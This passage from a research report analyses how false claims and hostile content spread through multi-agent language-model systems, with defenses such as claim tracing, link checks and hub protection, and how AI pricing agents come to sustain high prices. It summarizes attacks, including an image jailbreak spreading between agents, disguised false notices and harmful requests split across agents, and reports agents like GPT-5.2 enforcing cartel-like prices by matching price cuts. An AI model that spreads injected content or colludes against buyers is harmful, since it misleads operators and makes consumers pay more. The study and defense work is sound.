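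The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently and that the hub never rejects correct work. It also leaves out deliberate attacks and errors that spread from one worker to another. Its most doubtful input is the share of errors the hub catches. A hub that runs on the same model as its workers may overlook the same mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) accounts for such correlated errors in its mathematical limits on how much a second approval can help. The share can also fall during a task. Liu and colleagues found that verification failures were especially common in centralised systems, which they attribute to the hub's standard for judging the work gradually drifting away from what its workers are doing. An operator can estimate the share by planting known errors in the workers' results, including some late in long tasks, and counting how many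 the hub finds.

### Searching for a layout automatically

Designers can also use software to search for a good layout. GPTSwarm represents the agents as a graph in which each possible link has a probability. It samples layouts, tries them on training tasks and uses reinforcement learning to make a link more likely when layouts that contain it score well. AgentPrune starts with more links than the system needs and removes those that seem to contribute least, so the agents process less text. G-Designer trains a neural network to generate a layout for each question, so an easy question can get fewer links than a hard one.

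Searching for a new agent layout for every question takes a lot of computation. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TopoPrior, a method meant to reduce it. An existing search method collects layouts that worked reasonably well in several subjects. A neural network learns from these examples to propose a starting layout for a new question, and another search method then refines it. TopoPrior reduced the text processed while answering by up to 40 per cent and improved accuracy in most of the tests.

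Those tests used exam questions from MMLU and C-Eval. Kim and colleagues warn that results from such exams can be misleading for tasks where agents act in several steps, because voting can correct mistakes in an exam, but an early mistake in a longer task can affect everything that follows. A layout that does well on exam questions may therefore be a poor choice for an agent that edits files or books travel.

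These methods optimize for accuracy, low cost or both. TopoPrior, for instance, is trained to reproduce the example layouts, do well on the task and reduce unnecessary differences between subjects. Its training objective doesn't measure effects on people outside the system.

A search for the best layout can remove a useful safeguard if the score leaves out the harm that the safeguard prevents. Suppose a company scores each layout by its accuracy in percentage points, minus 1 point for every 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One agent checks replies for customers' private details. It uses 2,000 tokens and doesn't make the answers more accurate, so cutting its link raises the score by 2 points. The company can prevent this by subtracting an estimate of the harm to customers from the score. If it can't estimate that harm well, it can make the link permanent and let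 the search change only the others.

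## Limiting the spread of errors and hostile content

An orchestrator that checks its workers' results can catch an honest mistake before it reaches the final answer. But when agents read and reuse one another's messages over many rounds, a mistake that gets past the check can reach all of them. Hostile content, such as an instruction that an outsider hides in a web page for an agent to read, spreads the same way. To limit both, an operator can change the communication network or check what passes through it, but either measure can also hold back useful information.

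*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents come to accept a false claim. One agent treats another's message as established and builds on it. Repetition makes the claim look well supported, and agents store it in shared memory, where others find it later. The result can be what *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) calls a "collective false consensus".

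### A model of how claims spread

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, borrow a model from the study of epidemics. It follows one false claim through a network in rounds. An agent holds the claim if its output states it or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it. In each round, every holder has a chance β, the passing rate, of convincing each agent that reads its messages. Every holder also has a chance δ, the correction rate, of dropping the claim. If s_i is the probability that agent i holds the claim, then

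s_i(next round) = (1 − δ) s_i + (1 − s_i) × [1 − Π_j (1 − β s_j)],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages i reads. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of them convinces it.

While few agents hold the claim, it grows if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the network's spectral radius, a measure of how strongly the network multiplies whatever passes through it. To find ρ, give every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the average factor by which the numbers grow per step in the long run. In a ring, each agent reads two others, so the numbers double every time and ρ is 2. In a full mesh of ten agents, ρ is 9. In a star with nine workers, the hub adds up nine numbers while each worker only copies the hub's. All the numbers grow ninefold every two steps, so ρ is the square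 root of 9, or 3.

Suppose that ten agents have a passing rate of 0.05 and a correction rate of 0.3.

| Network | Spectral radius | β × ρ | Early change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.10 | −20% |
| Star | 3 | 0.15 | −15% |
| Full mesh | 9 | 0.45 | +15% |

Only the mesh exceeds the threshold of 0.3. A claim there initially doubles its reach in about five rounds, then levels off at about 29 per cent of the agents, because fewer remain to convince and holders keep dropping it.

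### Why claims spread faster in the experiments

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to groups of five language-model agents over five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout.

| Layout | Passing rate | Correction rate | Holders at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Full mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |

With five agents, the spectral radius (ρ) is 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, so β × ρ is 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the mesh. Both values are far above the correction rates, and the star offers no protection.

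The star looked safe in the ten-agent example because the passing rate there was 13 times lower and agents often corrected themselves. The claim in the fitted experiment was a random codeword, so agents had nothing to check it against and little reason to drop it. The fit therefore measures how easily text spreads rather than how easily agents come to believe something false. But correction may also be weak for meaningful claims. Fitting the model to logs of attacks that used meaningful false claims gave a correction rate of 0.02 or lower in all six systems. A separate fit for two of the systems gave 0.08 and 0.10, so these estimates are rough.

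The threshold also doesn't account for where a claim starts. A hub can pass a claim to every worker at once, while a worker can pass it only to the hub. At a passing rate of 0.67, a hub with four workers convinces an average of 2.7 of them in one round. Xie and colleagues tested both starting points in two common frameworks with a star layout. A false claim that started at the hub reached every agent, but when it started at a worker, the infection rate was 10 per cent in one framework and 16 per cent in the other.

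The formula also underestimates spread in the one-way chain. Messages there never return to an earlier agent, so the chain's spectral radius is 0, which implies that no claim can grow. But the codeword reached 92 per cent of the agents, because it only had to travel down the chain once. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor. It is most useful for comparing networks in which messages go back and forth.

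Having a reviewer on the team did not reliably stop errors from spreading. Researchers gave the first agent in each of six frameworks a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the frameworks, including some with a reviewer, every agent adopted the notice's claim, and in the sixth, 89 per cent did.

### Faulty and hostile members

Two papers from 2024 showed that hostile content can spread between agents. In *Agent Smith*, Gu and colleagues used an altered image to make agents ignore their safety rules. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the image spread like a virus through the agents' memories and conversations. The title of *Agent Smith* claims that a single image could affect a million agents. *NetSafe*, by Yu and colleagues, compared network layouts under several attacks. According to *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*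 (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026), it found that both the layout and the number of links affect how vulnerable a system is.

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) introduced errors into teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The accuracy score fell by 5.5 in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the top agent, which saw several answers to the same subtask and could discard a bad one. This advantage therefore depends on the top agent being reliable.

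Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, calculate what happens when it isn't. In their model, an honest agent's final opinion is a weighted average of its own starting opinion and what it hears from others, with a weight of ψ on the others. A hostile agent never changes its mind. In a star of N agents, a hostile hub determines a share

1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N

of the group's average final opinion. The table gives this share, and the equivalents for other positions, when ψ is one half and agents pay equal attention to everyone they hear.

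| Hostile agent's position | 6 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 53% |
| Anywhere in a full mesh | 31% | 10% |
| Worker in a star | 23% | 7% |

Adding honest agents reduces the influence of a hostile agent in a mesh, but barely reduces that of a hostile hub. Abedini and colleagues tested the model behind this prediction on six language models, which discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. It explained between 85 and 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the language model and the type of question.

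The two models give different predictions for the mesh. In the epidemic model, one successful message is enough to infect an agent, so every extra link adds risk. In the averaging model, an agent weighs a hostile message against honest ones, so extra honest neighbours reduce its effect. The epidemic model seems better suited to claims that agents can't judge for themselves, such as a notice that a file has moved. Averaging seems better suited to answers that agents have worked out themselves and can compare. Both models imply that a false claim does most damage when it starts at a hub. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in networks that agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash had formed themselves. Across 50 questions, false claims from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at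 the edge often stayed contained.

The way an attacker words a claim can matter more than the layout. When Xie and colleagues stated a false claim plainly, it rarely affected the final product. When they made it look like a routine or urgent part of the work, it succeeded in at least 77 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks. In the sixth, which has a star layout, it succeeded in 32 to 52 per cent of runs, but the other star framework was among the most vulnerable. Two systems with the same layout on paper can therefore differ greatly in how they pass messages on.

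A layout that protects a team against a hostile agent may not protect it against a hostile user. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to teams running on GPT-4o. In browser tasks, a star completed 31 per cent of them, a chain 16 per cent and a mesh 7 per cent. In coding tasks, the chain completed the most, at 42.5 per cent, while the star completed 17.5 per cent. Splitting a request into small assignments can hide its purpose from the agents that carry it out. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of the harmful browser requests in any layout, so using a better-trained model may protect more than changing the layout.

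### When a network can be both reliable and contained

Links between agents let them compare answers, but also give errors more ways to spread. Niu and colleagues work out the conditions under which at least one network can meet both a reliability target and a containment target.

For reliability, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. The answers are independent, and each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. The target then sets a minimum number of neighbours, k*. For containment, the expected number of further agents that an error reaches through each link, multiplied by the spectral radius, must be below 1. In a network with two-way links, the spectral radius is never smaller than the lowest number of neighbours that any agent has. If r is the expected number per link, a suitable network therefore requires

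r × k* < 1.

If this condition fails, no network meets both targets. If it holds, a connected network in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours meets both, provided such a network exists for that number of agents.

In the ten-agent example, an agent holding the claim passes it along each link at a rate of 0.05 per round and keeps it for an average of 1/0.3 rounds. So r is 1/6, and agents need fewer than six neighbours. Suppose each agent is right 80 per cent of the time on its own. The majority is then right 89.6 per cent of the time with two neighbours, 94.2 per cent with four and 96.7 per cent with six. A 90 per cent target can therefore be met with four or five neighbours, which rules out both the ring and the full mesh. A 95 per cent target requires at least six, so no network can meet it within the limit. Better checking that raised the correction rate from 0.3 to 0.4 would allow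 six or seven neighbours, making the 95 per cent target achievable.

The condition that agents answer independently is the most likely to fail. If agents share a model and make the same mistakes, an extra neighbour improves reliability less than the formula implies, but still adds a route for errors to spread.

The theorem also requires every agent to meet the target, but an operator may not need that. If nine agents work separately and send their answers one way to a tenth, the tenth can take a majority vote that is right about 98 per cent of the time in the same example. Errors can't circulate, because none of the others read the tenth agent's messages. However, the operator gives up discussion among the agents and depends on the tenth agent to count the votes.

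Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of Grok 4.3. They planted one false report and told agents how reliable it was compared with their own information. On average, 0.67 neighbours accepted the report when agents had two neighbours, 1.33 when they had four and 1.67 when they had five. A third of the exposed neighbours accepted it in each case, so adding links increased acceptance only by exposing more agents. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, the model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, so the experiment tested whether it could follow a rule, not how readily it accepts false reports. In the 12 tasks run to the end, the report reached 20 per cent of the other agents with two neighbours and 33 per cent with either four or five.

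### Cutting or delaying links

Cutting each agent's neighbours from nine to five in the ten-agent mesh would turn the claim's early growth of 15 per cent a round into a decline of 5 per cent. It would also leave agents with fewer answers to compare. Cutting links may achieve little if agents put more effort into the ones that remain. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender divides a fixed amount of influence among its neighbours, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of links. In their simulations of this case, the chance of a large outbreak still varied between 16 and 28 per cent with the number of neighbours, although the threshold measure stayed the same.

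Delaying messages gives agents time to correct themselves without removing any links. If agents in the mesh exchange messages only every second round, the claim grows by 15 per cent in one round and shrinks by 30 per cent in the next, a net decline of about 20 per cent. This takes twice as long and works only if agents check their claims in between. With the near-zero correction rates that Xie and colleagues measured, a delay would only postpone the spread.

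### Checking the most important links

An operator that can't check every message can start with the links where a false message would do the most damage. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) ranks links without any record of past attacks. A link ranks higher if many of the shortest routes between agents use it, if no other route connects the agents at its ends, or if those agents have few other links. The method also runs ordinary tasks with a link removed, or with its messages replaced by filler, and measures how much accuracy drops.

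Across eight layouts and five open-weight models, the most vulnerable fifth of the links accounted for more than half of the successful attacks on average. In customer-service tasks, the top tenth of the vulnerability ranking accounted for 34 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 16 per cent for links picked at random. Detectors on a fifth of the links prevented 32 per cent of attacks when the researchers used the ranking to place them, and 14 per cent when they didn't. With detectors in place, accuracy on ordinary tasks was 93.3 per cent instead of 97.4, because detectors also block some harmless messages.

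Checking a few links makes good use of limited resources, but it isn't a sufficient defence, because about two-thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Adding a second route around a bridge protects against lost messages, but according to the epidemic model it also helps errors spread.

Some defences work in several layouts. *AgentSafe* (2025) tested one on chains, rings, trees and full meshes of four to ten agents, and the defence lowered the paper's attack score in every layout. In a nine-agent ring, for example, it cut the score from 78 to 46.

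### Tracing claims to their source

Xie and colleagues built a program that checks messages between agents without changing how they are connected. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict the record to the sender, with the evidence. It treats new claims that do neither as uncertain. The light version labels uncertain claims and lets them through, the middle version verifies those that come from hubs, and the strict version verifies them all.

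The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of attack. A result is usable if the work is finished and doesn't contain the false claim. Costs are per usable result.

| Defence | Usable results | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 s |
| Filter that judges whole messages | 11% | 19,900 | 99 s |
| Tracing, light | 88% | 21,200 | 150 s |
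| Tracing, middle | 91% | 30,800 | 180 s |
| Tracing, strict | 93% | 57,600 | 218 s |

The whole-message filter kept the false claim out of 79 per cent of final results, but it usually stopped the agents from finishing their work. Removing single claims preserved the rest of each message. When the researchers turned off the program's ability to block claims, only 3 per cent of results were free of the false claim, about the same as with no defence, although the system used nearly five times as many tokens.

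The light version seems best for most purposes, since strict checking uses 2.7 times as many tokens to gain 5 percentage points. These results may be optimistic for open-ended work, because the researchers supplied a knowledge base for verification. Operators often have no such reference, and a true but new claim could remain unconfirmed for a long time.

Tracing may also slow a claim without stopping it. In one star framework, light tracing reduced the final share of agents holding the claim from 80 to 18 per cent, and strict tracing reduced it to 4 per cent. But β × ρ was still slightly above the fitted correction rate in both cases, so under the model the claim could have kept spreading in a longer run.

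A record of sources also helps after an error gets through, because it shows which later work depends on the mistaken claim. In one test, agents had produced an average of one round of affected work by the time a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds by the time it came at step 6. These figures measure how much work the operator would have to clean up, not how strongly agents resist correction.

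### Protecting the hub

The middle version of tracing in effect tests how well protecting the hub works. In the star framework, it raised the share of usable results from 58 to 86 per cent against one kind of disguised attack but made no difference against another. It used nearly as many resources there as strict checking, presumably because most claims pass through the hub. In the mesh, which has no hub, it used about as many resources as the light version and performed no better overall.

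Abedini and colleagues propose occasionally asking agents questions to which the operator knows the answers, and reducing the influence of agents that do badly. They report that this works even against attackers that adapt to it. The method requires a supply of such questions and someone to manage the scores. It should help most in a mesh, where agents can listen to others instead of a low-scoring agent. In a star, the workers hear only the hub, and the formula for a hostile hub's share doesn't depend on how much they trust the hub relative to others.

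Making workers rely more on their own evidence reduces a hostile hub's influence. In a group of six, the hub determines less than half of the average opinion if workers give what they hear a weight below 40 per cent. An operator can encourage this with stricter instructions or by giving workers their own sources to check. However, this stubbornness makes it harder for agents to agree, and an honest agent that is stubborn and wrong gains influence over the rest.

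An operator can also keep untrusted material away from the hub by having workers read web pages and pass on only short results in a fixed format. Infection rates were low when claims started at workers, which suggests that this could help. But a hub that never sees the original page can't tell whether a worker has misread it, so the operator loses some of the error checking that the hub was there to provide.

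## How selling agents come to keep prices high

Two sellers that compete every day, have few other rivals and can see each other's prices are well placed to cooperate. Each can reward the other for keeping prices high and retaliate if it cuts them. As in the earlier example of the two shops, though, they cooperate by not undercutting each other, so customers pay higher prices.

Because the sellers meet repeatedly, a price cut today can reduce a seller's profit later. If they met only once, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma and each would undercut the other.

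### When undercutting doesn't pay

Let C be a seller's profit per period when both charge the high price, D its profit in a period when it undercuts the other, and N its profit per period when both charge the competitive price. Suppose a dollar of profit next period is worth δ dollars today, where δ is below 1 because of interest and the chance that the market won't last. Suppose also that both sellers charge the high price until one of them undercuts, and then charge the competitive price in every later period. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger.

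A seller that never undercuts can expect

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A seller that undercuts now gets D once and N in every later period, which is worth

D + δN / (1 − δ).

Undercutting doesn't pay if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With C = 0.5, D = 0.7 and N = 0.2, a seller keeps the price high only if its weight on the future, δ, is at least 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If δ is 0.5, keeping the price high is worth 1.0 and undercutting is worth 0.9. If δ is 0.3, keeping the price high is worth about 0.71 and undercutting about 0.79, so the seller undercuts.

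The simulated market described earlier, with a competitive price of about $1.47 and a joint-profit price of about $1.93, has almost the same threshold. A seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while its rival stays at $1.93 earns about $41 instead of $33.75 for one period, then $22.30 a period after that, so the threshold is about 0.39.

Firms that change prices often will usually be patient enough to keep prices high, because at an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 99.9 per cent of a dollar today. Slow detection is a more realistic obstacle. If the rival takes T periods to respond, the undercutting seller earns D in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^T ≥ (D − C)/(D − N). If the right-hand side is 0.4 and δ = 0.9, sellers can sustain the high price with a delay of eight periods but not nine. An observation network that shows sellers each other's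 prices immediately therefore makes high prices easier to sustain.

Sellers can sustain high prices when the condition holds, but they may never reach them, because charging the competitive price forever is also stable. Human cartels often solve this problem by talking. Researchers have studied whether programs can solve it without exchanging messages.

### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Much of the current debate goes back to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which two Q-learning programs competed in the market just described. Each program chose among 15 prices based on both sellers' prices from the last period. It kept a table of 3,375 entries, which estimated the long-run profit from each price after each possible pair of past prices. The programs chose at random at first, then increasingly picked the price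 with the highest estimate.

After each period, the program moved one estimate part of the way towards

profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period.

The second term lets a program learn from punishment. If price cuts tend to start price wars, its estimates for the following periods fall, which lowers the estimated value of a cut.

With δ at 0.95, the programs reached profit gains of 70 to 90 per cent, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the joint-monopoly profit. In the dollar example, that means about $30 to $33 a period instead of $22.30. Prices were nearly always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rebuilt the experiment in another programming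 language and confirmed both the profit gains and the price wars.

Calvano and colleagues also tested the programs in conditions where punishment should not work. When they lowered δ to 0.35, just under the threshold, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent. Up to 12 points of that could come from the gaps between the 15 available prices. Programs without memory, which can't punish, also earned only slightly more than the gaps could produce. These results are good evidence that the high profits depended on the programs' ability to respond to each other.

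It is less clear that real sellers would learn this way. At mid-range settings, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about 19 months for a seller that changes its price every minute. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods, or about five weeks at the same rate. However, the punishments they learned made a one-period price cut unprofitable in only 36 per cent of his simulations.

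The result also depends on the learning method. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared table-based Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks. The neural-network methods generally settled closer to the competitive price, and soon outperformed Q-learners that had already finished training. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes further doubts. In one study, collusion disappeared if Q-learners experimented enough, and in another it broke down when programs moved from the market they trained in to a different one. There is also little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. The experiments therefore show that independent programs can learn to collude, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

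### Sellers that run on language models

Language models avoid the long training period because they can set reasonable prices from the start. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, latest version August 2026) put GPT-4 in charge of both sellers in the same kind of market. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to 100 earlier periods, then wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. Nobody told the agents how demand worked or that their rival was a program, and they couldn't exchange messages.

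The researchers used two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also included a warning against actions that would undermine profitability. The second included encouragement to experiment more and a note that a seller with a lower price usually sells more. They ran each prompt 21 times. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, some above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given this prompt could also state that lower prices sell more. An owner could therefore push prices up through wording that looks harmless.

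Fish and colleagues then looked in the agents' written plans for the reason prices stayed high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This shows that the text affected the price, which the plans alone don't show, but it doesn't show that the rival would have started a price war.

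The main findings also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the role of patience with DeepSeek-R1 agents. Two agents with a long time horizon charged about 22 per cent more than the competitive price, while two that focused only on current profit charged roughly the competitive price. The repeated-game condition predicts this difference, although the number of sellers and the differences between them also matter.

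### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each taking a different part of the market. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, studied language-model firms that repeatedly decided how much of each of several goods to sell. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which bases its own experiment on theirs, firms with a lasting memory came to specialise in different goods without messaging each other directly.

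Two firms can earn more by each selling a different good than by competing in both. Suppose each firm can sell two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 12 minus the total amount of it on sale. If the firms compete in both goods, each sells 4 units of each good at a price of 4 and earns 32. If each sells a different good, it sells 6 units at a price of 6 and earns 36, and buyers pay 50% more per unit.

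A firm can still gain by cheating. If it stays in its own market and also sells 3 units in the other's, it earns an extra 9, or 45 in total. The repeated-game condition then requires a δ of at least (45 − 36)/(45 − 32), or about 0.69. Firms can also specialise because each is better at making one good, so an assessor who sees a divided market still has to check whether a firm would gain by entering the other's part.

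### Evidence from petrol stations

The German petrol-station study mentioned earlier, by Assad and colleagues (2024), is the best-known evidence from a real market. According to Bichler and colleagues, margins rose 28 per cent in two-station markets when both stations adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies didn't change. The percentage rise in the pump price is much smaller. For example, a station that made 10 cents a litre would now make 12.8.

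If the software simply helped stations work out what drivers would pay, stations without rivals should have raised their prices too, but they didn't. Where two stations competed, prices rose only when both adopted the software, which also suggests that the effect came from how the programs interacted. But the study couldn't make one station cut its price to see how the other's program would respond. The stations may have been punishing price cuts, or their programs may have settled on high prices for another reason.

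### Why high prices need not be collusion

Tacit collusion requires sellers to avoid undercutting each other because they expect retaliation, so a high price is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learners raised prices by restricting output. The Q-learners restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions, although such programs can't sustain a cartel. They had probably just failed to learn the best strategy.

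Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found the same problem in language models. When two copies of Qwen3-8B set prices, they charged more than a monopolist would and earned 11 per cent less than competing sellers. In six of seven tests of open-weight models, prices also changed relative to the competitive level when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten. A change of currency unit shouldn't affect a seller's strategy, so these models were probably responding to the numbers in the prompt.

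Past prices also can't show whether the agents would punish a price cut. Fish and colleagues found that agents tended to follow their rival's earlier price changes, which fits a system of rewards and punishments. But a seller that maximises only its current profit also follows a rival's price cut to some extent, because its own most profitable price falls. Tran and Yu found an even stronger pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, when they told it to ignore future profits. They didn't test GPT-4, the model Fish and colleagues used, so it's unclear whether those agents would have punished a cut.

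### Forcing a seller to cheat

Tran and Yu use what they call a paired deviation test. They copy a running market, including both agents' histories and notes, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period. The original and the copy then continue with the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour should come from the cut.

Suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the researchers force one down to $1.63 in the copy. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still charges $1.81 in the original, it has fully matched the cut, and its response is 1. A response of 0 means it ignored the cut. A seller that only maximises current profit would respond by about 0.3 to 0.4, so a response must be larger than that to count as punishment. The cut must also be unprofitable for the seller that makes it, because otherwise the punishment wouldn't deter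 cheating.

The researchers checked the test on sellers instructed to punish, and it detected them. They also ran pairs of copies without a forced price cut. The two copies gave the same answer 94 to 98 per cent of the time for models on the researchers' own servers, but only 23 to 45 per cent of the time for models reached through OpenAI's service, which makes the OpenAI results noisier.

The table gives the main results for pricing.

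| Sellers | Profit gain | Rival's response to a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 0.86 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| Small Qwen3, trained against a copier | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Small Qwen3, trained against a cheater | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The Q-learners cut their prices by more than the cheater had, and the cheater lost money. This supports Calvano and colleagues' explanation. The Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its own, so they were punishing any departure from the usual prices, even one that helped them.

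Of nine language models that set prices from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Over eight sessions, it matched a 10 per cent cut almost exactly, on average. But only two sessions reached stable, cartel-like prices, and average profit wasn't significantly above the competitive level. The researchers later rebuilt those two sessions and forced six more cuts in each, and the rival matched every one in full in the next period. This is fairly strong evidence that GPT-5.2 can enforce a high price. However, the researchers chose the two sessions after seeing the prices, and two sessions are too few to show how common this is.

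GPT-5.2's written plans fit its behaviour. One plan was to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". Other models' plans were a poor guide to what they did. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses, but didn't retaliate when a rival cut its price.

### What training can teach a seller

The last two rows of the table come from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, which Tran and Yu trained by reinforcement learning. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed amount to its cost, and its price ended up near the competitive level. Tran and Yu then trained it against two simple programs.

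The first program always copied the model's last price. Because it matched any cut one period later, the model learned to keep its price high. The second program cheated by charging 10 to 25 per cent less than the monopoly price in about half of all periods, and only a costly price war would make it stop for a while. The model hardly ever tried a price war and never learned to start one. Instead, it learned to match the program's cuts.

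When the researchers paired each trained model with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their cost and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told them apart by prices or profits. The researchers then forced one copy in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent. The model that had trained against the copier didn't respond, and the copy that cut its price earned an extra 39 per cent of one period's competitive profit. The model that had trained against the cheating program matched the cut in full, and the copy that cut its price lost 18 per cent.

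Those figures for the second model come from one training run. Of nine runs against the cheating program, seven produced models that kept prices well above the competitive level when paired with copies. Four of those seven enforced the high prices, two of them only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share that produce enforcement could be from 14 to 79 per cent. The enforcement was also weak, because in re-runs price cuts of up to 5 per cent raised the seller's profit even when the rival matched them.

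The mechanism is still worrying because the researchers rewarded the model only for its own profit against a rival that undercut it, yet it learned a response that can sustain a cartel between copies of itself. A firm that trained its agent against discounters might unintentionally get the same result, and the effect would appear only if a competitor used the same agent.

The test can miss a seller that punishes only large or repeated price cuts, and it requires a market that researchers can copy. The trained models were small, and GPT-5.2 was the only proprietary model in the pricing tests. Its behaviour makes it plausible that more capable models would punish price cuts more often.

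### Why the cause matters for the remedy

Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, and add that we can't verify how human executives coordinate either. This is a good reason for an operator to act on high prices before it knows what causes them, but the cause affects which action will work.

The profits given earlier were 0.5 per period at the high price, 0.7 from undercutting and 0.2 under competition. Without discounting, a seller that keeps its price high for ten periods earns 5. A seller that undercuts throughout earns 7 if its rival doesn't respond, but only 2.5 (0.7 + 9 × 0.2) if the rival switches to the competitive price after the first period.

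When rivals don't punish price cuts, each owner could earn more by correcting its own agent. An operator can help by giving agents better information about demand, or by warning owners that their prices are too high. One new seller that prices sensibly may be enough to start bringing prices down. Hiding rivals' prices or slowing responses would achieve little, because the agents aren't responding to price cuts.

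When sellers punish price cuts, better information about demand could make the problem worse by helping them find the most profitable high price. A single seller that priced competitively would also face retaliation. The operator has to make cuts harder to detect or punish, or more rewarding. Whether sellers punish cuts also matters legally, because the law generally tolerates high prices without an agreement, so an authority may have to rely on remedies like these.

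Calvano and colleagues suggest that firms would soon drop programs that price badly, so mistakes are unlikely to become a concern for competition authorities. That seems right for Qwen3-8B, which earned less than it would have under competition. The argument is less convincing for the small model trained against the copying program. Its owner would see profits 50 per cent above the competitive level and have no obvious reason to try a lower price, even though doing so would have increased profits.

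Changing an agent's instructions can sometimes stop real enforcement as well as correct a mistake, so the remedies for the two overlap more for programs than for people. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of GPT-5.2's cartel-like sessions with the same prices and written plans, but changed the sentence stating the agent's goal so that only current profit counted. The agent then followed price cuts by 0.40 on average, about what a seller with no interest in punishment would do. But a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to make that change, and an operator that doesn't write the sellers' prompts can't make it for them.

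## Market rules that make tacit collusion harder

An operator that can't rewrite sellers' instructions can still change the market they sell in. Sellers that retaliate against price cuts keep prices high only if they value next period's profit at least (D − C)/(D − N) times as much as this period's, where C is the profit from keeping the high price, D the profit from undercutting it and N the profit under competition. A market rule can raise that threshold by making undercutting more profitable, high prices less profitable or retaliation weaker.

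### Showing buyers the cheapest sellers

A platform decides which offers buyers see, so it can give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied two such rules in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). Under the simpler rule, each buyer sees only the few sellers with the lowest current prices.

In the earlier example, C is 0.5, D is 0.7 and N is 0.2, so the required weight is 0.4. If extra exposure raises D, the profit from undercutting, to 0.95, the required weight becomes 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. A seller that gives next period's profit a weight of 0.5 would now undercut.

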